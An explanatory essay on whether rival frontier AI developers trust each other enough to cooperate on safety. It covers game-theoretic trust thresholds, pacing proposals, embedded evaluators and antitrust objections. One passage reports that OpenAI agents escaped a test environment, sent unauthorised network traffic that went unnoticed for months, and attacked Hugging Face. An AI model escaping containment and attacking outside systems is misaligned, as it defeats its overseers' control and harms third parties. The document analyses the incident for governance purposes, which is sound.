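# Trust and mistrust among frontier AI developers as a condition for safety cooperation

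## The rival developers, the ways they could cooperate, and what trust means

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability. The five that matter most for the question of trust are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though Chinese companies such as Alibaba also compete with them. Several of the five say they would be more careful if they could count on the others to do the same. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone in a group would do better if all cooperated, but each member expects to do better by not cooperating. Safety cooperation means anything rivals might do about this problem, from sharing safety findings to slowing down together.

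The five stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Company | Founded | Founders' previous employer | Current standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; Google bought it in 2014 | University College London (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg) | Completed its Gemini 4 family on 18 November |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Various, among them Y Combinator (Sam Altman), Stripe (Greg Brockman) and Google (Ilya Sutskever) | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November; level with Anthropic on a leading index |
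| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November; listed on Nasdaq on 19 November |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk already ran Tesla and SpaceX, and had co-founded OpenAI | Belongs to SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI; develops the Grok models |
| Meta | 2004; its AI laboratory, 2013 | None (Mark Zuckerberg was a student); the laboratory's first head, Yann LeCun, came from New York University | Launched a new model family on 12 October |

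The leading developers are closely matched. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, reported that the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored about 174 on the capability index of the research institute Epoch AI. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at roughly $70 billion. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models in the year from those three companies and Meta. The only evidence so far that Meta belongs in the leading group is its own claim that its October models can compete there, which Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*.

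### Why care is expensive in a close race

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe the burdens of careful development in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A careful developer pays for data curation, testing, and research into a system's social effects. It may have to abandon a project or hold back a finished product. It may also have to limit the product itself, as when the maker of a self-driving car caps the car's speed.

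Safety testing also takes time. A company that releases first can win customers who then find it troublesome to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and staff. Suppose two developers both expect to release a model in June, and each has planned six weeks of safety testing. One cuts its testing to two weeks and will now finish a month ahead. The other can accept second place or make the same cut. If it makes the cut, the two finish together again but with less-tested models, an outcome known as a "race to the bottom" on safety.

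The argument holds only if being first brings a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and wait until regulation is clearer. Drug companies also gain from speed, but regulators and liability law keep them from racing to the bottom. Anthropic, at least, tells investors that its position in the race matters a great deal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's share prospectus as saying that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI systems to automate its own research. If that is right, a lead of a few months could grow by itself. A close race makes matters worse, because a developer can then take the lead by being slightly less careful.

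### Four forms of cooperation

The ways in which rivals could cooperate differ mainly in what a company loses if it does its part and the others do not.

Of the ways developers could cooperate, sharing safety information exposes a company least. Its researchers might find a phrasing that gets past their own model's refusal to help with a weapon, discover that it works on rival models too, and tell the rivals. If the rivals never share anything in return, the company has given away some research time. It may still benefit if the warning prevents an incident at a rival. Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Sharing is riskier when a finding reveals how the company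 trained its model or a weakness it has not yet fixed.

Developers can go further and test each other's models. Company A gives company B's researchers access to a model, perhaps with some safeguards switched off, so that they can look for dangerous behaviour. Even if B offers nothing comparable in return, it learns where A's model is strong and where it fails. B could publish A's faults and none of its own, or train its own model on the outputs of A's model, a practice called distillation. A can end the access, but B keeps what it has learned.

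Common standards constrain a company repeatedly. Developers might agree, for example, to release no model until outside assessors have run a fixed set of tests. If B signs and quietly skips the tests, A accepts a delay at every launch that B avoids, and Amar Ujala counted twelve Anthropic models in 2026 alone. Other industries have tried common standards, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members accept inspections, with Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, possibly because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

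Developers risk the most when they cooperate by slowing development. A company that delays its next model while a rival continues may lose customers, staff and its position among the leading developers, and its bills do not shrink. Under its agreements to rent computing from SpaceXAI, Anthropic will owe about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic would still have to pay this during a pause, but it could use idle training capacity to serve customers or do safety research, so not all of the money would be wasted.

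This order is rough, since telling a careless rival about a serious security hole could hurt a company more than adopting a mild standard, and a two-week delay could hurt it less than a strict standard. The companies keep competing on products and prices in all four kinds of cooperation, and competition law would forbid many agreements to stop.

### Trust, and three things that resemble it

Trust here means one developer's estimate of how likely a rival is to hold back if the developer does too. Askell and colleagues use nearly the same quantity, the probability one company assigns to the other cooperating, and note that the word has other meanings. Each estimate is for a particular kind of conduct, so an executive might think a rival 95% likely to report a security flaw but 10% likely to delay a flagship model.

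A rival is trustworthy if it would hold back when it expected the others to. Trust is an estimate of this, and the estimate can be wrong. A secretive company that would keep every promise may get little trust, and a persuasive one may get more than it deserves. When companies trust each other too little, they miss an agreement that both sides wanted, and when a careful company trusts too much, it falls behind a competitor that never meant to slow down.

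Confidence in a contract doesn't require trust in the supplier's intentions, because courts enforce contracts and the supplier wants the income. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, whose Grok models compete with its own. Google is also a rival and a supplier to Anthropic, as well as an investor. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) names it among the buyers in a $26 billion private placement of Anthropic's shares. Contracts still leave gaps. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the big cloud providers might favour their own AI products in pricing or in access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

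Inspection offers a different kind of assurance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper about states racing to build superintelligent AI, separates commitment from verification. A commitment device, such as a penalty, changes what a party gains by breaking its word. Verification makes a breach visible so that the other side can respond, but leaves those gains unchanged. Either can raise A's estimate of how likely B is to hold back, but that estimate then depends on the commitment device or the verification, and may collapse if it is removed.

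Personal liking is the easiest of the three to mistake for trust. Suppose the chief executives of two developers fell out years ago and no longer speak. Their security teams still have an informal agreement that whichever finds a new way past the safeguards both companies use will tell the other within a day. Over two years each side has sent nine warnings, all of them genuine. Each executive would be astonished if the other side withheld the tenth, since a disaster at either company would lead regulators to act against both. The executives dislike each other but rely on each other's conduct. Now suppose that two old friends run rival companies, and one promises the other over dinner to delay a launch. The next morning his board overrules him. The friend who expected a delay was wrong about what the company would do, even though the friendship was real.

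Trust between companies depends partly on who can overrule whom within each company. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders collectively control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to undo a promise that the founders wanted to keep, though the founders could still change their minds.

### Two companies, one choice

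Game theorists reduce the problem to two companies, A and B, that each make one choice without knowing the other's. Each can keep a costly level of care (cooperate) or drop it (defect). In the matrix below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for the company overall, counting money, reputation and whatever weight its leaders give to the danger. T, for temptation, is the payoff a company gets by dropping care while its rival keeps it.

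| | B keeps care | B drops care |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps care** | 4, 4 | 0, T |
| **A drops care** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose T is 5. If B stays careful, A gets 4 by doing the same and 5 by dropping care. If B drops care, A gets 0 by staying careful and 1 by dropping care too. A therefore does better by dropping care whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both drop care and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. More trust does not help here, at least when the companies meet only once, because A would gain by dropping care even if it were certain that B would stay careful.

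Now suppose T is 3, perhaps because a careless winner would end up in charge of a model it cannot control, which makes winning this way worth less than arriving together safely. A then does better to take care if B takes care, by 4 to 3, and to drop care if B drops it, by 1 to 0, so each company wants to do whatever the other does. This is the assurance game, also called the trust dilemma or the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. It has two stable outcomes, one good and one bad, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do. The trust threshold, the lowest probability of B's cooperation at which A does better by taking care, depends on the exact payoffs.

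A company in the prisoner's dilemma has two reasons to be less careful: it can gain by exploiting a careful rival, and it can suffer if it is careful and its rival is not. In the assurance game only the fear of being exploited remains, but that can be enough. Katzke and Futerman imagine a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that a rival state will build one with equally bad results, so it decides to build.

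They argue that a race between states is nonetheless an assurance game. If superintelligence would be as decisive as advocates of racing assume, the risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power at home are also grave enough that a state would prefer to hold back if it were confident its rival would too. The argument applies only partly to companies. No company expects a missile strike for getting ahead of a competitor, and an executive who thinks loss of control unlikely will set T much higher than a worried executive would.

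The two companies may therefore be playing different games, one with a T of 3 and the other with a T of 5. In a single encounter, only the company with a T of 3 is trustworthy, because it would hold back if it expected the other to. A therefore has to estimate whether B would rather match care than exploit it, and whether B expects A to be careful. Even if both companies prefer mutual care, both can still drop it because each is unsure what the other expects.

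Askell and colleagues acknowledge that such a matrix leaves out several complications. Companies can take more or less care, they can neglect safety without deciding to, and their rivals may be unable to tell whether they have kept an agreement. Askell and colleagues add that a single-round game probably makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, because real developers interact repeatedly.

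### What would count as evidence of trust

Outsiders can see neither a company's payoffs nor its private estimate of its rivals. They have to work from what companies say and do.

Developers make many public statements about cooperation, but these are hard to interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its global peers agreed and that someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A company could sincerely say this in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, it prefers mutual cooperation (4) to mutual defection (1), and enforcement would stop its rival from defecting to get 5. An offer to slow down without enforcement, in the expectation that others would follow, would be stronger evidence that the company sees the situation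 as an assurance game.

A company's promises about its own conduct bear on whether others can trust it, but don't show whether it trusts them. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In its prospectus, the company warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit. This is weak evidence of distrust, because lawyers list every conceivable risk in such documents. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, spoke more directly in February, when the company dropped its commitment to pause. He told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead",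 as quoted in the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

Risks that a company has actually taken are better evidence of trust than its statements. A company might open its model to a rival's testers before receiving any access in return, or hold back a finished model while a competitor's is weeks from release. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the company would have lost if the rival had taken advantage. A delay risks little if the model was not ready anyway, and a huge contract with a competitor shows reliance on the contract rather than trust in the competitor. Some acts are also costly signals, meaning that a developer intending to defect would lose too much by imitating them. These acts give rivals a reason to think the company trustworthy, while its willingness to go first is a sign that it trusts them.

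The most informative evidence is what a company does after a rival has visibly held back, but it is also the scarcest. If company A postpones a launch and company B then postpones its own, or adds tests it had planned to skip, both have grounds to expect more of each other next time. The cluster of launches in November 2026 doesn't provide this evidence, because none of the companies had publicly held back. Even a clear case can be misread. If B launches while A waits, B may prefer to launch whatever A does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or it may have been willing to match A but mistaken the delay for a technical problem. To distinguish these, an observer would need to know what B could see of A's reasons.

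## Four views on whether rivals must trust each other

In the assurance game, a company takes care if it expects its rival to. Some observers think this describes the frontier developers well, and that the developers lack that expectation. Others think that inspection can create it, that companies have reasons to be careful whatever their rivals do, or that rivals should not cooperate at all. Few people hold only one of these views. Dario Amodei wants a law to bind his rivals and also hopes that Anthropic's example will improve them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown partly because he expects each company to be careful without one. The numbered premises below give the strongest version of each view, which is sometimes stronger than what any one holder has said.

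### Trust is necessary, and there is too little of it

1. A company that takes costly care loses ground to rivals that don't.
2. It will therefore pay for such care only if it thinks its rivals likely enough to do the same.
3. The leading developers don't think this likely enough, at least when the care in question is a slowdown.
4. They will therefore go faster than most of them would like, until trust rises or someone changes the payoffs.

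In 2019, Askell and colleagues set out the theory behind the first two premises. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, starting with high trust. The other four concern payoffs: a large gain if everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates when others don't, a small gain from exploiting a rival that cooperates, and a large loss if everyone defects. Trust partly depends on these payoffs, because anything that makes cooperation more attractive to one company gives its rivals a reason to expect it to cooperate.

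Changes in trust also tend to reinforce themselves. If company A learns that company B has skipped a test, A expects less of B and cuts back its own testing, and when B notices, it cuts back further. If B skipped the first test by mistake, both companies end up less careful because of a misunderstanding. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in forgiving occasional lapses, though a company that forgives a deliberate one may encourage another.

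They left open whether AI developers would face a collective action problem at all. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that developers now face one and are failing to solve it. Each company can slow itself but not the others, they say, and a company that paused alone would leave the world no safer because the others would carry on. They also expect investors who have bet on speed to resist a slowdown, and cite an estimate by The Information, a news site, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If they are right about the investors, more trust would help less than the fourth premise implies, because a company under that pressure might refuse to slow down even if it were certain that its rivals would.

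A slowdown also requires trust in several rivals at once. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, describes a "weakest link" problem: if Meta stays out, the other companies have to keep up with it, and there may effectively be no slowdown. Zuckerberg repeated in October that he rejected the idea. Even without an open refusal, a joint slowdown becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows. If each of four rivals is 80% likely to hold back, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four do so is about 41%.

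The weakest-link argument applies only if the company staying out is close enough to overtake the rest. A company a year behind could carry on for months while the leaders waited and still not overtake them. Meta may be close enough to do so. Forlini reports that the testing firm Vals ranked Meta's new Muse Wonder model first on cybersecurity tasks.

The second premise would be in doubt if a company held back at a real disadvantage to itself while expecting its rivals to carry on. OpenAI came close to doing this after hundreds of its agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and slowed its wider development, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. It did so before Amodei proposed that the industry slow down together.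 But OpenAI had just lost control of its own models, so carrying on was dangerous for it whatever anyone else did. A similar pause by a company whose models had behaved well would be much stronger evidence against the premise.

### Checking and law can take the place of trust

1. To slow down safely, a company needs to know what its rivals are doing. It can manage without knowing what they would like to do.
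2. Outsiders who work inside each company can find this out and report it.
3. A government can impose the same limits on every developer in its territory and punish breaches, so that defecting no longer pays.
4. A company can then hold back even if it thinks badly of its rivals.

Such a company would still trust its rivals in the sense defined earlier, but because of the inspectors and penalties rather than the rivals' goodwill.

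In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law impedes them. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to taking them in without waiting for anyone else. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* likewise suggests that it may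 be best to begin with domestic regulation, before any international agreement.

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies made a more modest claim (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They describe each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", say that the tools for slowing everyone together don't exist, and ask the US government to support an international effort to build them. Someone could agree with all of this and still think the tools might never work well enough to replace trust.

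Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, whose chief executive later rejected a coordinated slowdown. The signatories disagreed about what should follow, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

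Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry-wide standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown, as Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports. Elon Musk suggests that developers give competitors early access to their models to look for security risks. His plan would need some trust, because a competitor could exaggerate a fault to delay a launch, or keep quiet about one it hoped to exploit.

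Mowshowitz supports evaluators and audits but doubts that they are effective. He thinks a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but disclosed little of importance. He also says that developers have given evaluators less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Others question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR, the evaluator Amodei gives as an example, receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. The connection isn't evidence of bias, but Anthropic's rivals would have to decide whether to trust METR, so they would need to trust the inspector instead of their competitor.

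This view would be hardest to defend if evaluators with full access missed a serious breach for months. Insiders have already missed one. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from its agents in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. An outside evaluator might also have to deal with a company that was trying to conceal a breach.

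### Self-interest or a good example is enough

1. A careless company harms itself. Customers leave, courts award damages, and a model that nobody can control threatens its maker along with everyone else.
2. A visibly careful company attracts customers and staff.
3. Its rivals notice and copy the practices that attract them.
4. Care can therefore spread without any company having to predict what the others will do.

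Zuckerberg relies mainly on the first premise. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him saying that every developer has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) adds two of his reasons, that users will not want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems do. As an example, he says Meta held back its AI assistant, Muse, for several months to make it safer, without first asking its rivals to delay anything.

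The Muse delay shows less than Zuckerberg suggests. He was describing his own company's conduct, and the product was an assistant, so the delay need not have slowed Meta's work on more capable models. It may not have hurt Meta much commercially, since Forlini reports that Muse went to the top of Apple's App Store after its release. Zuckerberg also says that Meta has committed most of its computing power to serving users, leaving less for the race to build AI that improves itself. That would be a more relevant form of restraint if outsiders could check it.

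Askell and colleagues explain why the market might not be enough to ensure safety. Companies have good reason to make products safe when customers can judge their safety, but buyers of a complex AI model mostly can't. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a disaster would cost a trillion dollars and the company is worth a hundred billion, the company won't factor in most of the damage. *Radical Optionality*, a work on AI governance, similarly grants that companies want to avoid catastrophic failures but sees serious limits in leaving safety to the market.

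Amodei's "race to the top" argument depends on the second and third premises. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for talent and customers pushes its rivals to adopt it. He explicitly distinguishes this from building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his November essay he explains how this works in recruiting. When candidates say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

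He names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. The evaluators offer a public example. Shortly after Anthropic made its commitment, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. OpenAI might have done it anyway, since Altman said the pace of development had been a major subject of discussion inside the company.

Mowshowitz objects that the race to the top also speeds up AI development. Anthropic tries to build some of the most capable models so that its example will influence competitors, and this pushes them to build faster as well as more carefully. He considers even Anthropic's level of safety badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the added care is worth the added speed. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. He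 also writes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which Mowshowitz uses to argue that Anthropic doesn't need to be in front.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does, but not always. Their disagreement depends on how much more influence a company gains by being first and how much faster its rivals move as a result, and neither of them estimates these quantities.

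This view would be hard to maintain if a company dropped a well-known safety practice and lost neither customers nor staff. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026, yet by November its revenue exceeded OpenAI's and its stock market debut had set a record. This counts against the view but does not refute it, because Anthropic kept other practices that may have mattered more to recruits, and probably few customers had chosen a model because of a promise about hypothetical pauses.

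### Cooperation between rivals is itself the problem

1. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly restrict what customers can buy, much as a cartel does when it limits output.
2. The companies proposing this lead the market, and new rules would burden them less than they would burden newcomers.
3. Each company can deal with the dangers it creates, and existing law can punish it if it fails to.
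4. Rivals therefore don't need an agreement, and the public would be worse off if they trusted each other enough to make one.

On this view, trust between rivals is dangerous because cartels need it too. A company that agrees to keep its output low must be fairly sure that the others will not secretly increase theirs.

Amodei, Altman and Musk all backed pacing on the same day in September. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) remarks that in any other industry this would be called a cartel. Within days, four consumers sued under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had agreed to slow AI development. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) says their complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,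 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged harm fell on paid subscribers.

The proposal to loosen competition law for safety work has attracted particular suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, although they also propose a way to organise safety talks in the meantime. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that legitimate collaboration on safety is already legal and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. All of them object to a special exemption, but one can share that objection and still want rivals to exchange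 safety findings. The conflict with antitrust law is sharper over a joint pause. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

Critics also suspect the proposers' motives. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies while established ones could afford to comply, and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules that govern it. Amodei answers in a post on X, archived by the newsletter The Code, that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He adds that Anthropic's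 preferred form of pacing would restrain the very best models but not those catching up. This answers the concern about small companies well, but it doesn't address the worry that the leaders would stop competing with one another. The rules that Congress or the companies eventually settled on might also differ from those Anthropic prefers.

Some sceptics doubt the danger itself. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who accuses the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Il Foglio accepts that the July incident was a real problem, but questions whether the world needs a global agreement on pace to stop an agent escaping from a badly configured test environment. It prefers certified containment, tighter permissions, rapid incident reports and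 full liability for negligent releases. Those remedies fit the July incident well, but they are less suited to Amodei's main worry, that AI will improve faster than anyone can learn to control it. One company's good containment would not slow a rival that was automating its own research.

Il Foglio also distinguishes between the parts of Amodei's plan, which weakens the blanket charge of collusion. Accepting evaluators means that Anthropic spends money and gives up confidentiality and some freedom to manage, so the newspaper considers that commitment credible. It is more suspicious of the demands that would also bind competitors. If smaller companies closed the gap and prices kept falling during a slowdown, that would be strong evidence against the cartel reading, since a cartel is supposed to protect its members from both.

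### The questions on which the views part

People who think trust is necessary assume that a careful company does badly when its rival is careless. In the previous section's matrix, a company with a careless rival gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being careless. If Zuckerberg is right about customers and liability, the 0 might be a 2. With a temptation payoff of 3 (for being careless while the rival is careful), being careful would then be better whatever the rival did, and no trust would be needed. The payoffs probably differ between forms of cooperation, so he could be right about product safety and wrong about slowing the development of frontier models.

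Amodei, Altman and Musk have publicly agreed that development should be slower or more careful, but they may all believe this and still expect one another to carry on as before. The critics in the fourth group suspect that the companies already trust each other too much, and the lawsuit is an attempt to prove that they have an agreement. If the weakest-link argument is right, though, what matters is whether the others trust the company least inclined to join.

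**Do rivals match each other's restraint?** OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, and Zuckerberg said he too favoured independent evaluators, but he rejected a coordinated slowdown. Evaluators cost a company far less than a late launch, so neither response is good evidence of how rivals would react if one developer delayed a finished model. On Amodei's race-to-the-top view, they would eventually feel pressure to be more careful too, whereas Forlini's argument implies they would use the time to get ahead.

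Checking can stand in for trust only if the evaluators see what matters and somebody acts on what they find. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that at most developers today an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. American law could give outsiders that power at home, but it would not bind a developer in China. Supporters of such a law therefore have to show either that the American lead is long enough to allow a slower pace, or that Washington and Beijing could verify each other's promises.

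## How much trust a one-time choice requires

Whether a company needs to trust its rival, and how much, depends on the payoffs. Askell and colleagues label one company's payoffs a if both companies cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. In the earlier matrix these were 4, 0, T and 1. Each is an expected value that already accounts for the company's attitude to risk, so a company that dreads falling behind has a lower b than one that would accept second place.

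### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the company's trust in its rival. If the company cooperates, it gets a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. If it defects, it gets c with probability p and d with probability 1 − p. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

which rearranges to

p × (a − c) > (1 − p) × (d − b)

The gap a − c is what the company gains by matching a careful rival instead of exploiting it. The gap d − b is what it loses by staying careful when the rival doesn't. If both gaps are positive, the company is in an assurance game, and solving for p gives the trust threshold:

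p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two gaps, so a company can work it out without putting an exact value on each outcome. If the company loses twice as much by being let down as it gains by matching a careful rival, the rival must be at least twice as likely to cooperate as to defect, which makes the threshold two-thirds. If the gaps are equal, as they were in the earlier matrix with T at 3, the threshold is one-half.

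The formula doesn't apply if either gap is negative. When c exceeds a and d exceeds b, as in the earlier matrix with T at 5, the company is in a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough.

When a exceeds c and b exceeds d, the company does better by cooperating whatever its rival does, so it needs no trust. If Zuckerberg's argument about customers and liability is right, developers are already in this position. A strong commitment device would be a deliberate way to put them there. Katzke and Futerman say that such a device works if it makes cooperating the best choice even against a rival that defects, and that this will lead the rival to cooperate too. They give a public promise as an example of a weak device, because a company that breaks it loses only some credibility.

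In the remaining combination, where c is above a and b is above d, the company cooperates only if it thinks the probability that its rival will cooperate is below the formula's result. Suppose a is 4, b is 2, c is 5 and d is 1. The company might believe that two careless developers would probably cause a disaster but that one probably wouldn't. It would most like to race while its rival takes care, but it would rather be the only careful company than have both race. It cooperates only if it thinks the rival is less than 50% likely to do so, so a sincere promise from the rival to be careful would make the company less careful. Askell and colleagues note that extra trust weakens the incentive to cooperate in games like this, which economists call anti-coordination games.

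### What the five factors change

Take a company for which a is 10, b is 0, c is 8 and d is 4. It values winning alone a little less than mutual care, because it would win with a poorly tested model. Since a exceeds c by 2 and d exceeds b by 4, the threshold is 4/6, or 0.67. If the company thinks its rival is 60% likely to cooperate, it expects 6 from cooperating and 6.4 from defecting, so it defects even though it prefers mutual care to every other outcome.

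Each of the five factors that Askell and colleagues list changes one term in this calculation. High trust raises p, and the other four lower p*.

| Factor | Change in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises from 0.60 to 0.70 | The threshold stays at 0.67, and the company now passes it |
| Shared upside | a rises from 10 to 12 | The threshold falls to 0.50 |
| Low exposure | b rises from 0 to 2 | The threshold falls to 0.50 |
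| Low advantage | c falls from 8 to 6 | The threshold falls to 0.50 |
| Shared downside | d falls from 4 to 2 | The threshold falls to 0.50 |

The four lower rows give the same threshold only because each change is 2 points. With 4-point changes, a higher a or a lower c would reduce the threshold to 0.40, while a higher b or a lower d would reduce it to zero, because a company that loses nothing by being careful alone doesn't need to predict its rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, changing b and d doesn't produce an assurance game. The company has to value mutual care more, or winning alone less, before trust can make any difference.

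Some measures change several payoffs at once. Askell and colleagues point out that customers who pay more for safe products raise both a and b, and that fines for carelessness lower both c and d. In the example, a fine worth 2 points reduces c to 6 and d to 2, and the threshold falls to 0.33. The fine lowers the threshold more than a 2-point change to any single payoff would, because it makes exploiting a careful rival less attractive and also reduces what a developer loses by being careful alone. A fine of more than 4 points would remove the need for trust.

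A close race has the opposite effect because it raises c. If c reaches 9.5, the threshold is 0.89. The rival can make the same calculation, so the company also has reason to lower its estimate of p.

Hostility between companies also matters because losing to a company one detests may feel worse than losing to another. If hostility lowers b from 0 to −4 and changes nothing else, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.80. Executives who dislike each other may therefore need more trust than friends would before they cooperate.

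Askell and colleagues also consider cases in which one company prefers mutual racing to mutual care, although mutual care is worth more to the two companies combined. Suppose the leader values mutual care at 5 and mutual racing at 6, while the follower values them at 10 and 1. Together they get 15 from care and 7 from racing. The follower could offer the leader something worth 4, perhaps computing time or a licence, on condition that both take care. The leader would then get 9 and the follower 6, so both would gain, provided the leader couldn't get more than 9 by racing alone. A payment to a competitor for going slower would be an obvious target for an antitrust suit.

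### Several rivals at once

Suppose a developer has five rivals, such as the four other leading American companies and Alibaba, and one careless rival would hurt it as much as five would. It then needs to be 67% confident that all five will cooperate. If their decisions are independent, it must be about 92% confident in each of them, because 0.92 to the fifth power is about 0.66.

The required trust falls if mutual racing looks worse. If an accident convinces the company's leaders that d is only 1, the threshold for a single rival drops to 0.33, and the trust required in each of five rivals drops to 0.80. This assumes that b stays at 0. If a careless rival's accident would also ruin the careful company, b would fall too, and the required trust would drop by less.

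| Number of rivals that must all cooperate | Trust needed in each if d is 4 | Trust needed in each if d is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

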